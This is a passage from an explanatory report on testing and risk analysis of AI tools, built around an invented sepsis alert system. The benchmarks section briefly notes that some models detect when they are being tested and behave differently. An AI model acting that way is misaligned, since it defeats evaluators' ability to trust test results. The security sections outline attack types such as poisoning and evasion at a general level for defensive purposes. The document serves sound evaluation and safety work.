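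Wrong labels can distort these measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, used as agents to carry out tasks. One customer service benchmark had errors in its answer key, so agents that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. Likewise, if doctors overlooked some sepsis cases in the test records, the sepsis tool's correct alerts for those patients would count as false alarms.

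Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight, however serious they are, and a single run does not show whether errors repeat. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks in every run, so people can learn to do those tasks themselves. They can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. These models are no longer the newest, so the gap may have changed.

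### Robustness and security

A robustness test needs a specified change in conditions. For example, the provider of the sepsis tool could delay all blood results by two hours and measure sensitivity again. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 71%, the tool misses nine more of every 100 patients with sepsis when results are delayed. An acceptance criterion might require sensitivity to stay above 75% under this delay.

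A robustness score covers only the changes included in the test, and different changes can give very different results. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) has separate scores for inputs deliberately altered to cause errors and for inputs that differ substantially from the training data. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical failures such as timeouts, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

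In a security test, the change comes from someone who wants the system to fail, so testers have to specify the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy open for comment until 18 December 2026, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the sepsis tool, testers might assume an intruder who wants to suppress an alert and can change laboratory values but can't see the model's parameters. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. If 2 of 200 attempts suppress the alert, the rate is 1%.

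Even a low attack success rate can leave a system exposed, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate is also a poor guide to how often a more capable attacker would succeed, such as one who has stolen the model and can rehearse on a copy. It may be low only because the testers weren't very good at attacking.

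### Privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of patient records that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

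ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. When it is close to zero, training is almost equally likely to produce any particular model with or without a given patient's record, so the model reveals very little about whether the record was included. δ (delta) allows for a small probability that this guarantee fails, and researchers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm calculates how each record would shift the parameters and shrinks any shift above a set size. It then averages the shifts and adds random noise before updating the model.

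If δ is zero and an attacker starts with a 50% belief that a patient's record was in the training data, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the model can raise that belief to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), where ε is the privacy budget. This limit is 62% when ε is 0.5, 73% when ε is 1 and 99.97% when ε is 8. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) describes budgets of about 5 to 10 as strong privacy, although the formal guarantee at that level rules out very little.

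Real attackers may learn much less than the bound allows, so testers also measure what an attack achieves. In a membership inference test, they give an attack program equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, and count how often it correctly identifies which are which. Random guessing would be right half the time. Membership can be sensitive in itself, for example if all the training records came from an HIV clinic.

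A membership test covers only the attacks the testers tried, and the average may be near 50% even when an attack identifies a few unusual patients almost every time. Differential privacy protects those patients too, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the hospital's database or the hospital from using records without consent. It also doesn't stop a model from inferring private facts, even about patients whose records were never in the training data.

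### Explanations and documents

To test an explanation, a provider has to find out whether the factors it names really influenced the result, and whether people understand it.

A faithfulness test addresses the first question. Suppose the sepsis tool attributes an alert to falling blood pressure. The tester replaces the blood pressure readings with normal ones and runs the model again. If the score barely moves, the explanation was probably wrong. The tester repeats this for many alerts and checks that changing the factors ranked high in each explanation affects the score more than changing those ranked low. The test can mislead if the altered record describes a patient who could not exist, because the model may respond to it strangely. It can also mislead when two measurements carry the same information, because the model may use both, so changing only one has little effect.

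For the second question, researchers might run a user study in which they randomly assign nurses to see alerts with or without explanations, include some wrong alerts, and count how often each group follows the wrong ones or dismisses the right ones. The provider learns more from this than from asking nurses whether they find the explanations reassuring. But nurses who know researchers are watching may read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. An explanation can also pass both tests when the alert is wrong, because it may accurately describe bad reasoning.

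Transparency and accountability are harder to express as numbers, so the evidence for them consists mostly of documents and records. ISO's list of suitable information includes data sources, labelling protocols, design choices, performance, limitations and residual risks. An auditor can check these records by picking an alert from six months ago and seeing whether the provider and the hospital can answer questions about its history, such as who approved the release of the model version that produced it.

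An auditor could score the answers, for example as nine out of ten, but the missing answer may be the important one. More disclosure isn't always better, since ISO warns that revealing some details can violate privacy, security or confidentiality. Even a complete file may contain false information.

### Fairness and an unavoidable conflict

Researchers usually measure fairness between groups by comparing how often a model gives each outcome or makes each kind of error. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes several common measures.

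| Measure | What must be equal for both groups of patients |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of patients who get an alert |
| Predictive parity | The share of alerts that are right (positive predictive value, or PPV) |
| Predictive equality | The share of patients without sepsis who get a false alarm (false-positive rate) |
| Equal opportunity | The share of patients with sepsis whom the tool misses (false-negative rate) |
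| Equalized odds | Both the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate |

All of these measures depend on which groups the testers compare, and they can miss unfair treatment of a group that nobody recorded. A provider can also satisfy them by making the tool worse for the group it had served better.

Some of the measures conflict whenever the condition is more common in one group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an equation that links the error rates to p, the share of a group who have the condition:

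false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false-negative rate).

The equation follows from counting alerts. In a group of N patients, the tool catches N × p × (1 − false-negative rate) cases, and for each one it raises (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false alarms. Multiplying these two numbers gives the total number of false alarms. Dividing that total by N × (1 − p), the number of patients without the condition, gives the false-positive rate.

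Suppose the sepsis tool serves two groups of 10,000 patients. Sepsis develops in 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. The provider wants an alert to indicate the same probability of sepsis in both groups, so it requires a PPV of 30% in each. It also wants the tool to miss the same share of sepsis cases in each group, 20%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 1,000 |
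| Cases caught | 400 | 800 |
| False alarms | 933 | 1,867 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| False-positive rate | 9.8% | 20.7% |

A patient without sepsis in the second group is twice as likely to get a false alarm, and perhaps antibiotics they don't need. The provider can lower the second group's false-positive rate to 9.8% and keep the miss rate at 20%, but then the PPV in that group rises to 47.5%, so an alert would indicate a different probability of sepsis in each group. More data or a better algorithm won't remove the conflict unless the model produces no false alarms.

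Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a tool with the same PPV and miss rate for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Which measure should take priority depends on how each error affects people. If a false positive leads only to a short visit from a nurse, equal miss rates probably matter more. If it leads to treatment with a powerful drug, unequal false-positive rates are harder to defend. The provider has to choose before testing, because afterwards it can usually find some measure on which the tool looks fair.

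### What privacy costs in accuracy and fairness

The accuracy a model loses to privacy protection depends on the data. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical AI. The table shows the AUC from some of the studies that tested more than one privacy budget.

| Data | No differential privacy | Larger budget | Smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 89.7% | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) |
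| Abdominal CT scans | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8) | 92% (ε = 0.5) |
| Tabular health data | 98% | 92% (ε = 10) | 70% (ε = 1) |

The tabular result is the most worrying for a sepsis tool, because such a tool uses vital signs and laboratory values, but a single study can't settle what would happen with other data. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe an exception in which privacy protection barely changed the performance of chest X-ray models when one group of researchers tested them on images from other institutions. The noise may have stopped the models from learning peculiarities of the hospitals that supplied their training data.

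DP-SGD may reduce accuracy more for small groups than for others. A patient unlike most others in the training data tends to cause a larger shift in the parameters, so DP-SGD shrinks that patient's contribution more. Demelius and colleagues tested how consistent this effect is by training neural networks with and without DP-SGD on six datasets, for tasks such as predicting income, bar exam results and re-arrest. They set ε at 5 for their main results.

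Overall accuracy fell on all six datasets. The accuracy gap between groups grew significantly on four of them, but other fairness measures often gave different results. On the income data, for instance, the accuracy gap grew but the gap in AUC did not. Adjusting the training settings for DP-SGD improved accuracy on every dataset but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three. This adjustment can leak some private information, because the best settings depend on the data.

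*FAIRPLAI* (2025) covers some of the same data. On COMPAS, the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions was 24 percentage points under strong privacy protection and 7 points when ε was 10. On the income data, it stayed between 16 and 22 points at every privacy budget. Demelius and colleagues made three comparisons of the same kind of gap on COMPAS, each using a different performance measure to choose the training settings, and found a significant increase in only one.

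A provider therefore has to measure how much privacy protection degrades its model on its own data, using the fairness measures it chose in advance, because it can't look this up in the literature. If no model meets its limits on privacy, sensitivity and fairness all at once, it can collect more data, relax a limit or abandon the product. NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts transparently and in a way they can justify, which is difficult if a model fails a limit and they drop that limit without saying so.

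### Benchmarks for language models

Language models can do many tasks, so testers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Some benchmarks measure a single property. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) uses several of these, including TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit fluent but false answers; HarmBench, which measures resistance to attacks; and BBQ, which measures social bias.

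Other benchmarks cover many properties at once. DecodingTrust (2023) tests for toxicity, stereotypes, privacy leaks and several other problems. TrustLLM (2024) has a framework of eight dimensions, including transparency and accountability, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing. But *TrustLDM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for a newer type of language model, notes that TrustLLM tested 16 models on only six dimensions. TrustLLM did not score transparency or accountability, probably because they depend more on what a company documents than on how its model answers questions.

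Newer benchmarks are often more specific to one use. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests language models for mental health support. It covers familiar properties such as privacy and robustness, but also whether a model recognises a crisis, directs the person to help, and avoids sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its fairness test checks whether the model's response changes when the demographic details of a case are changed.

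Benchmark scores can depend heavily on the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) reports that replacing task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" template lowered the pass rate of Llama 3 8B, a small older model, from 100% to 90% at extracting information and from 93.3% to 80% at following the rules for answering from supplied documents. But the model's general instruction-following improved. The test sets were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a provider that changes its prompt can't assume that old test results still apply.

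Scores also depend on the grader. In automated evaluations, another language model often grades the answers, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This makes large tests affordable, but graders can disagree. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge the safety of 141 answers, while varying the wording of the graders' instructions and the randomness of their output. About 44% of the variation in results came from graders disagreeing about particular answers, and about 4% came from the wording. The graders mostly agreed on the overall share of safe answers (94%), but not on the borderline cases.

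These percentages depend on the statistical method, and a different one put the graders' share at 87%, but the practical lesson is the same either way. Using three graders and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, by 49% at nine times the cost. Raising the cost to 120 times reduced it by only another 3%. Most published benchmarks don't report uncertainty from these sources, so small differences between models' scores may mean nothing.

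Developers can also exploit this variation by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Messing cites an earlier finding that Meta tried 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the highest score. In Messing's simulation, a developer who picks the best of ten versions gains 0.26 points on a five-point scale through luck alone. Averaging over three graders and five sets of instructions cuts this advantage by 46%. Without such safeguards, a developer with enough attempts may pass by chance, even if the limit was fixed in advance. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which repeated testing doesn't fix.

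### NIST's proposal for designing a test

A benchmark score is little help in predicting how people will use a system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation goal. The agency has since proposed a broader method in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

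The framework has no standard list of tests and no pass mark. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) writes that an organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. It then defines what to measure, builds and runs the tests, and finally interprets the results and questions what they prove. NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon, a series of "Events" in which testers use "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the sepsis tool, one event could be a replay of old patient records and another a simulated night shift, with alert logs and staff questionnaires as tools.

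NIST tried combining different kinds of tests in an earlier programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot that included field testing, tester questionnaires and annotated conversations. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a plan to arrange measurements of all seven trustworthiness characteristics in a tree. Each branch would summarise the more detailed results below it, so readers could trace a poor result to its source, which they can't do with a single score.

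The TEVV-Athlon draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Marks, a risk consultant, expects pressure to turn the framework into a checklist, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. Marks suggests that people ask what an evaluation left untested before they rely on it.

However, a flexible framework lets the organisation choose the objectives, which is a disadvantage for patients because a provider could choose ones that its tool already meets. For example, it could measure how quickly nurses respond to alerts and never count the patients who got no alert. Someone has to work out how the tool could hurt people before anyone can tell whether the tests cover the right things.

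## Defining the use and finding the hazards

A provider can't list the hazards of its AI tool until it has written down how people will use it. For example, if the tool misses a case of sepsis, the error is more dangerous on a ward where nurses mostly visit patients in response to alerts. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard, like ISO 14971, puts defining the use before identifying the hazards.

### Writing down the use

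The intended purpose is the use for which the provider supplies the system, including the intended users and conditions of use. The EU definition includes what the provider states in sales material, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. If the provider of the hypothetical sepsis tool promises early warning "anywhere in the hospital" in a brochure, it will struggle to argue later that the intended purpose excluded the maternity ward.

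A provider might be tempted to write "The tool helps hospitals detect sepsis" and leave it there. A more useful version would be:

> The tool alerts nurses on general adult wards that a patient may develop sepsis within six hours, so that a doctor can examine the patient. It needs new vital signs every four hours and new blood results every day. It does not order tests or treatment, and it does not replace routine observations.

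This version names the users, the patients, the operating conditions and how much the tool does by itself. Without these details, the provider can't work out the tool's sensitivity, because the vague purpose doesn't establish which alerts count as successes. In the invented hospital, the tool flags 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis. Suppose doctors had already started antibiotics for 150 of those 400 before the alert appeared. If the purpose is to detect sepsis, the sensitivity is 80%. If the purpose is to warn staff before they would have acted anyway, only 250 alerts count, and the sensitivity is 50%.

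The consequences of an error depend on the tool's degree of autonomy. If the tool only alerts a nurse, its 950 false alarms lead to 950 visits. If it ordered blood tests by itself, they would result in 950 needless tests, and if it started antibiotics, up to 950 patients would get a drug they didn't need. Annex D of ISO/TS 24971-2 defines six levels of autonomy, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF.

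A provider can also narrow the purpose when the tool works badly for some patients. In CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the European edition of the specification's final draft, ISO notes that manufacturers can restrict the intended use if the training data came from particular patient groups and performance differs for others. The provider of the sepsis tool could exclude maternity wards, for example, because pregnancy makes the model's predictions less reliable. This is honest about the tool's limits, but it leaves pregnant patients without the tool's benefits. It also works only if staff know about the restriction and follow it, and some won't if the tool appears on every screen in the hospital.

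Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC adds that it can be intentional or unintentional. ISO emphasises that it includes use error, for instance when a lack of transparency leads people to misunderstand the device. People often misuse a system just because they are busy. With a sepsis alert model, a nurse who can't close a form without entering a temperature may type 37, and the model then treats an unmeasured patient as one without a fever. A ward manager may use the absence of alerts to decide who can go home. Another AI system may copy "no alert" into a summary of the patient's notes, where a doctor reads it as "no sepsis".

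The provider has an incentive to call awkward uses unforeseeable, because then it doesn't have to deal with them. That claim is harder to make once the provider has watched a few night shifts or asked the hospital how staff treated the last alarm system it bought.

### Who should be in the room

ISO asks for a broad team with seven kinds of knowledge. In a small company, one person can presumably cover more than one of them. The questions in the table are invented, but they show why ISO wants this mixture.

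| Knowledge of | A question this person might ask about the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Developing models and learning algorithms | Does the model use any data that appear only after a doctor suspects sepsis? |
| Information technology | What do the wards see when the network fails? |
| Simulation and algorithm testing | What score does a patient with no blood results get? |
| Software validation | How can we verify that the "missing data" warning works? |
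| Usability engineering | Can a nurse tell "low risk" from "not enough data"? |
| Clinical workflow | Who is responsible for an alert during a change of shift? |
| Data management | Did all the hospitals record sepsis in the same way? |

The list does not include patients. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus advise developers to work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A patient who speaks little English might explain that her symptoms are missing from the notes the model uses because nurses rarely ask her how she feels, whereas a data manager would see only an empty field.

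### Where the hazards of AI come from

Annex B of ISO/TS 24971-2 is a table of examples with 15 rows. Each row gives a hazard, a foreseeable sequence of events, a hazardous situation, a possible harm and potential risk controls. According to NSF, the table covers data quality, overfitting, bias, data storage, overtrust, problems with the algorithm or model, functionality, and diagnostic information. NSF considers the table the most practically valuable part of the specification, but notes that ISO rarely explains how to measure these problems or how much of each is too much. NSF also warns manufacturers not to treat the document as a checklist. A provider that only copies the rows will miss hazards specific to its own product. Providers can also search for hazards by following the model from its data to its use and asking at each point what could go wrong.

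The data may not represent the patients. If the sepsis tool was trained on data from three university hospitals, it may do worse at a small rural hospital that orders fewer blood tests. The labels may also be wrong, which is harder to discover because the test data usually contain the same mistakes. Suppose that, besides the 500 recorded cases, doctors missed sepsis in another 100 patients, mostly older people without a fever. The model was trained on records in which doctors had overlooked the same kind of patient for years, so it flags only 10 of them. The test still shows a sensitivity of 80% because it counts only recorded cases, but the true figure is 410 of 600, or 68%.

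Labels can be accurate but record the wrong thing. Developers often want to predict something they can't observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, so they train the model on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The danger is that the proxy may match the target less closely for some people than for others.

Training can then produce a model that relies on features with no useful connection to the condition. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These show that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may perform differently for people who rarely see a doctor. The sepsis tool's model might similarly raise the score whenever a doctor orders a lactate test, which doctors often do because they already suspect sepsis. The tool would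 then alert staff to patients they were already worried about without flagging those they had overlooked.

ISO counts learning from such non-essential features as one cause of overfitting. But comparing training and test errors won't expose the lactate problem if the test patients come from the same hospitals, where doctors have the same habits. To find it, the provider needs data from other hospitals, or someone to review the list of features and ask why the lactate order is on it.

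A model can also fail without any obvious sign when conditions differ from those in its training data. Suppose the invented tool was trained on results for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre, where a normal value is around 80. The laboratory then switches to milligrams per decilitre. A patient with badly failing kidneys now has a value of 4 instead of about 350, and the model treats this as no cause for concern. If the laboratory had switched in the other direction, every healthy patient would have appeared to have severe kidney failure, and staff would have quickly noticed and called the provider. ISO warns that isolated and unforeseen failures can occur even in devices developed according to best practice, and highlights "silent" failures because they can remain undetected. Drift can also cause silent failures, but more gradually.

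Attackers are another source of hazards. The draft taxonomy by Hamin and colleagues sorts attacks by type of machine learning method, life cycle stage and attacker. It covers data poisoning, privacy breaches, evasion (altering an input so that the model errs) and abuse (turning the system to the attacker's own purpose). According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the new draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that act through other software, and has a separate index of attacks on them. For a sepsis tool that only raises alerts, the older categories are more useful.

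The life-cycle stage matters because different people have access at different times. Poisoning the sepsis tool requires access to the training records, perhaps years before the first patient is at risk. Evasion requires access to a patient's readings during use, which every nurse on the ward has. If the hospital ranks its wards by number of alerts, a ward manager has a motive to round heart rates down. This would be evasion without any hacking, and a team that considers only outside criminals would overlook it.

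The tool may also change how people behave. Overreliance is the best-known example, but others are less obvious. If nurses measure flagged patients more often, those patients' records become more detailed than everyone else's. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show an alert but no sepsis. A provider that later retrains the model on such records could teach it that the warning signs are harmless.

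Finally, the provider depends on other companies. The sepsis tool may run on a rented server, receive results through another firm's laboratory software, and use someone else's language model to read the nurses' notes. Any of these suppliers could change its product without telling the provider, so the team should ask what each can change and how anyone would notice. The language model adds another problem, because ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes devices that use one. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky", since language models are also machine learning models, and says manufacturers of hybrid devices will have to decide for themselves what the exclusion covers and justify their decision.

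### A case where cost stood in for need

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from the United States, where health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict who needs them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

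At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse at any given score. These measures matter because a count of diagnoses is itself a proxy and misses undiagnosed illnesses.

The software did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. If the developer had checked fairness by comparing predicted with actual costs, the software would have passed.

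Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in the health care system. Because of this difference, a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate Black patients' needs, and more accurate cost predictions would not have helped.

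To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
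| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three models on the first two measures, but the share of Black patients in the group almost doubles from the first row to the last. In a separate simulation with the original software, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

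Doctors did little to correct the problem, although they had a say in who joined. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%. This suggests that a provider can't rely on "a doctor makes the final decision" as its answer to every hazard.

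The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then switched to a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

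There were reasonable grounds for using cost as the original label. Part of the programme's aim was to save money, sicker people do tend to cost more, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most common tools. But the stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and nobody seems to have asked for which people cost and health needs would differ. With a clear statement of purpose, the provider can make this comparison in perhaps an afternoon, before training anything.

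Data can also help in choosing a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels, on this case. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. However, the researchers already knew which label that was, and someone still has to think of the alternative labels and the groups to compare.

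### Asking how each part fails

ISO requires manufacturers to look for hazards in both normal and fault conditions, since people can get hurt even when nothing breaks. Safety engineers use a different method for each condition.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), as described in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), starts from the parts of a system or process. The team lists each function of a component, or each step of a process, and asks how it could go wrong. It scores each of these failure modes from 1 to 10 on the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance of detection. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. The multiplication makes sense only if a 10 for detection means the failure is very hard to detect, which is how engineers normally use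 the scale.

The sepsis tool has to receive blood results, and one failure mode is that they arrive three hours late. The team might give this an 8 for severity, a 5 for likelihood because the laboratory is often busy, and a 7 for detection because the screen doesn't show the age of the results. Multiplying these scores gives 280. A frozen screen might also get an 8 for severity, but a 3 for likelihood and a 1 for detection because nurses would notice it at once. Its product is 24, so the team would fix the late results first.

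The scores need careful interpretation because very different hazards can get the same total. A rare failure that could kill a patient (10 × 2 × 2) and a common nuisance (2 × 5 × 4) both score 40.

FMEA works very well for the components around a model but is less helpful for the model itself, whose errors rarely come from a single faulty part. The team can learn more by treating development as a process and analysing how each step could fail. For example, the step "choose the label" can fail because the label misses cases that doctors overlooked.

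### Asking how control can be inadequate

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent and can be used to find hazards that arise even when no component fails. The team first identifies the people with a stake in the system, the losses that matter to them, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom, through which actions, and with what feedback. Next, it goes through each control action and asks when omitting it, doing it wrongly or doing it at the wrong time would be unsafe. Last, it works out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

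For the sepsis tool, one loss is a patient dying of treatable sepsis. In the control structure, the doctor controls treatment, the nurse observes the patient and calls the doctor, and the tool prompts the nurse. The nurse's readings are the tool's main feedback from the patient. An unsafe control action would be the nurse not calling the doctor while a patient is getting worse.

This can happen even when the software performs as designed and the nurse's priorities are sensible. On a busy night, the nurse visits the patients with alerts first and postpones the others. The patient in bed 12 has no alert, so nobody takes new readings. Without new readings, the model keeps producing the same low score, and the patient can deteriorate for hours without an alert.

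An FMEA team might list "vital signs out of date" as a failure mode. But it would probably give "nurse forgets" as the cause and recommend a reminder, because nothing on the worksheet prompts the team to notice that the tool itself caused the missed visit. Timing raises other problems. If an alert disappears once someone acknowledges it, a nurse at the end of a shift may acknowledge it and assume that the next nurse will call the doctor.

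STPA also has drawbacks. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely each scenario is, so a team can end up with a long, unranked list. It also depends on an accurate picture of the ward, which the provider's engineers may not have. Rismani and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, and it seems sensible to use STPA for the ward and FMEA for the data pipeline and the development process.

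Either way, the team should trace each finding to the harm it could cause. These four rows for the invented tool follow the layout of Annex B but omit its last column, which covers risk controls.

| Hazard | Sequence of events | Hazardous situation | Harm | Method most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine values in the wrong unit | The laboratory changes units; the software accepts the new numbers; the score stays low | A patient with sepsis and failing kidneys has no alert, and staff take this as reassurance | Permanent kidney damage | FMEA of the data inputs |
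| Training labels that omit sepsis without fever | Doctors overlooked such cases; the model learned that these patients are healthy; the test data contained the same error | An older patient with sepsis gets a low score on a ward that relies on the tool | Death after late treatment | FMEA of the labelling step |
| A low score based on old readings | Nurses visit patients with alerts first; nobody measures the others; their scores don't change | A patient gets worse between visits with nobody watching | Organ failure | STPA |
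| A false alarm | The hospital tells nurses to start antibiotics after every alert, although the provider intended an examination by a doctor | A patient without sepsis receives a drug to which they are allergic | Severe allergic reaction | STPA, with the list of foreseeable misuse |

In the last two rows, the model's error is ordinary or absent, and a more accurate model would not remove either hazard.

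### How well these methods work for AI

There is little evidence on how well failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) work for machine learning. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The researchers asked about current practice, explained the two methods, and collected first reactions. They concluded that both methods could give suitable structure to disjointed and inconsistent work, but that companies would find it hard to fit them into the industry's fast pace. Only two of the 30 were engineers, and an hour's interview can't establish whether a method finds hazards.

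Rismani and colleagues summarise an earlier, more pessimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. The study also identified weak incentives for teams, the speed of development, and a tendency to underestimate the work that a robust system takes. These obstacles would hinder any careful method, whether a team chose FMEA or STPA.

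*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of a text-to-image system. A case study like this can show that a method produces a list of hazards, but not whether the team would have found the same ones in an afternoon of ordinary discussion. To learn that, someone would have to give similar teams the same AI system, assign each team a method at random, and count how many of the problems that later occurred were on that team's list. None of these three studies did so. Safety engineering's good record in aviation and medical devices is a reason to expect some benefit, though engineers in those fields could usually specify how each part should behave.

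In the case of the cost label, an FMEA of the labelling step would have led the developer to ask how cost might differ from need, and an STPA would have led it to ask how the health system learns of patients whom the software passes over. Neither method would have supplied the answer. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care for the same level of need. The developer needed someone on the team who knew this, and a meeting where that person could raise it before anyone trained the model.

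## Estimating how likely and how serious the harm is

A provider that has found forty hazards can't deal with all of them at once, so it needs to estimate how often each one would hurt someone, and how badly.

### From missed alerts to a number of harms

In Annex C of ISO 14971, the probability of harm is the product of P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that this situation leads to harm. According to Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management IEC 62304*, software can contribute to P1, but harm requires factors outside the software, such as a clinician who acts on a wrong output.

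In the invented hospital, 5% of patients develop sepsis and the tool misses 20% of them, so P1 is 5% × 20% = 1%, or 100 patients in 10,000 admissions. If one in ten uncaught misses causes serious harm, P2 is 10% and the probability of serious harm is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, or 10 patients in 10,000. This calculation assumes that staff catch none of the misses, although they would notice some of these patients anyway.

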